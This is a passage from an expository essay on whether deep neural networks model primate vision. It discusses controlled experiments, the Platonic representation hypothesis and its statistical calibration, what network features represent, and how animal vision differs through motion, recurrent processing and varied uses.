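Bowers and colleagues recommend controlled experiments, in which researchers change one property of the images and check whether people and networks react in the same way. The cue-conflict images of a cat with an elephant's skin are an example. They conclude that, by this standard, networks account for almost none of the main findings about human vision.

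Several results answer part of this criticism. Ren and Bashivan note that researchers have used networks to design images that produce chosen patterns of response in a monkey's neurons. This goes beyond correlations across existing photographs, although it intervenes only on the input and not on later processing steps. In *Hierarchical optimization predicts plasticity in the macaque inferior temporal cortex*, Sörensen, DiCarlo and Kar (2026) report that models can also predict how IT changes after a monkey learns to recognise objects, which is harder to explain by a confound in one set of images. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues trained networks on human judgements, and their results suggest that neural networks in general need not share the failures of current ones.

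Although Bowers and colleagues don't discuss this, the example of the clocks also shows that two systems can share contents without sharing a mechanism, and that a close correlation with something that has a content is not enough to have that content. Both clocks represent the time, despite their different mechanisms, because people use them to tell the time. The shadow of a lamp post also varies reliably with the time, but it does not represent it if nobody uses it that way.

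### Do networks converge on one representation of reality?

Some researchers compare networks with one another instead of with brains. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that networks' representations converge as the networks become more capable, even when some process images and others process text. They suggested that this happens because the networks are all approximating the same underlying reality.

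One measure of convergence between vision networks and language models uses photographs with captions. For a photograph of a horse, a researcher finds the ten other photographs that a vision network represents most similarly. The researcher then uses a language model to find the ten captions closest to the horse's caption. If three of those captions belong to photographs among the first ten, the overlap is 0.3. Among 1,024 pairs, chance would give 10/1,023, or about 0.01. More capable language models have a greater overlap with vision networks.

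Other measures compare all of the similarities at once. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that these global measures tend to rise with a network's size even when there is nothing to find. Layers with more units produce higher scores by chance, and researchers who report the best match between any two layers have more chances of a high score when the networks have more layers. Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling the captions many times, which breaks the link with the photographs, and finding a threshold τ that few shuffled scores exceed. The calibrated score is

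(s − τ)/(1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and any negative result becomes zero. Suppose a pair of small networks scores 0.4 with a threshold of 0.2, while a pair of large ones scores 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4. The calibrated scores are 0.25 and 0.17, so the apparent advantage of the large networks disappears.

Across 204 pairs of vision networks and language models, the correlation between a language model's capability and its global similarity to vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after calibration. The correlation between capability and the overlap of nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks' representations are becoming more alike in which things are close neighbours but not in the distances between them.

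This may concede too much, because the calibration can itself remove a trend, as Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle*. The threshold for the best match among many layers, they say, depends on properties that change with a network's size. For one family of language models, calibration turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and global similarity into −0.85. When they compared fixed layers instead of the best match, the trend kept its sign, so they consider the question of global convergence open. They also caution that the overlap between neighbours depends on the number of images. The ten nearest neighbours of a horse among 1,000 photographs may include any large animal, while among a million they may all be brown horses facing left. Two networks could therefore share neighbours in the small set but not in the large one.

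Landau and Keren argue that none of these measures could show what the networks represent. The measures compare patterns of similarity among activations, so the disjunction problem applies to them too. If two networks each have a feature that is active for horses and for cows at night, the features match perfectly whatever they represent, and both networks may be making the same error. Landau and Keren conclude that the evidence is compatible with a much weaker claim than Huh and colleagues' proposal, namely that networks trained on large collections develop similar useful structures.

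This problem of content differs from the problem of calibration, though Landau and Keren take the dispute over calibration as a practical illustration of it. Better statistics can correct for chance similarity, but the problem of content would remain even if two networks matched exactly. Shared training data makes that problem worse. If several networks learned to rely on texture, their agreement would reflect how their training photographs look rather than what makes something an elephant.

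Landau and Keren would instead identify the parts of each network that carry content, then examine how those parts affect later processing and contribute to success and failure at a task. They also question whether it makes sense to ask about content without specifying a task. If they are right, resemblance to a brain can suggest what a feature might represent, but a researcher still has to find out how the network uses that feature.

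### Where the comparison with animals breaks down

Even if a feature matched a neuron for every photograph, the two could differ in content because they belong to systems with different histories and uses. One difference is the range of conditions under which selection or learning took place. An animal sees the same object from many angles, in changing light and against different backgrounds, and its ancestors did so for millions of years. These conditions separate cues that may always occur together in a collection of photographs. They rule out more of the rival contents and make it easier to say which environment is normal. Gokce and Schrimpf's results suggest that variety also matters for the match with neurons. Training on photographs of places gave a poorer match than training on general collections of objects, and training on handwritten digits barely improved the match.

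Animals also move, and so do the things they look at. In *Better, But Not Sufficient*, Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026) trained a decoder to predict which way an object was moving in short videos, using either activity in monkey IT or the features of a network. They then tested it on videos that replaced the object and its surroundings with random pixels, leaving only the motion. The decoder still worked with IT activity, but it fell to chance with features from networks trained on video. Animals can also check what they see by moving. If an animal mistakes a shadow for a rock, walking around it provides new views that correct the mistake, whereas a classifier gives its only answer from a single photograph.

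Even within a single glance, many connections in the visual cortex carry signals back to earlier areas, whereas activity in an ordinary classifier passes through each layer once. In *The illusory simplicity of the feedforward pass* (2026), decoders identified the category of an image more accurately when they received the course of IT activity over about a fifth of a second than when they received a single pattern. The advantage disappeared when a decoder of the same kind received an unchanging pattern, so it came from the timing of the activity and not from a more powerful decoder. IT may therefore represent an object partly through a sequence of states, which has no counterpart in a network that produces one activation per unit.

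Animals also use vision for more than recognising things, since it guides reaching, walking and escape. *STSBench* describes work on another pathway in the visual cortex, in which a network trained to estimate its own motion predicted neural activity better than one trained to recognise actions. Bowers and colleagues doubt that evolution optimised vision for classification, since different pressures acted on it at different times. They suggest that vision recovers the properties of objects in the scene, which are useful for many tasks, including reasoning about what one sees. Each use provides evidence about what a visual representation's content is. If an animal climbs over something, hides behind it and avoids bumping into it, the content "rock" explains this behaviour better than "grey patch" does. A classifier's features usually contribute to a single choice of label, which either content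 may explain equally well.

Distribution shift also causes errors in animals. Frogs snap at pellets, and people misjudge heights in an Ames room even when they know how it works. A frog in a laboratory full of pellets would fail as badly as a classifier shown a hairless cat for the first time. But the frog's snap fails because pellets do not feed it, and that standard does not depend on anyone's labels. What the frog's state represents is still disputed, so even in an animal, knowing that the behaviour failed does not always show which state was false.
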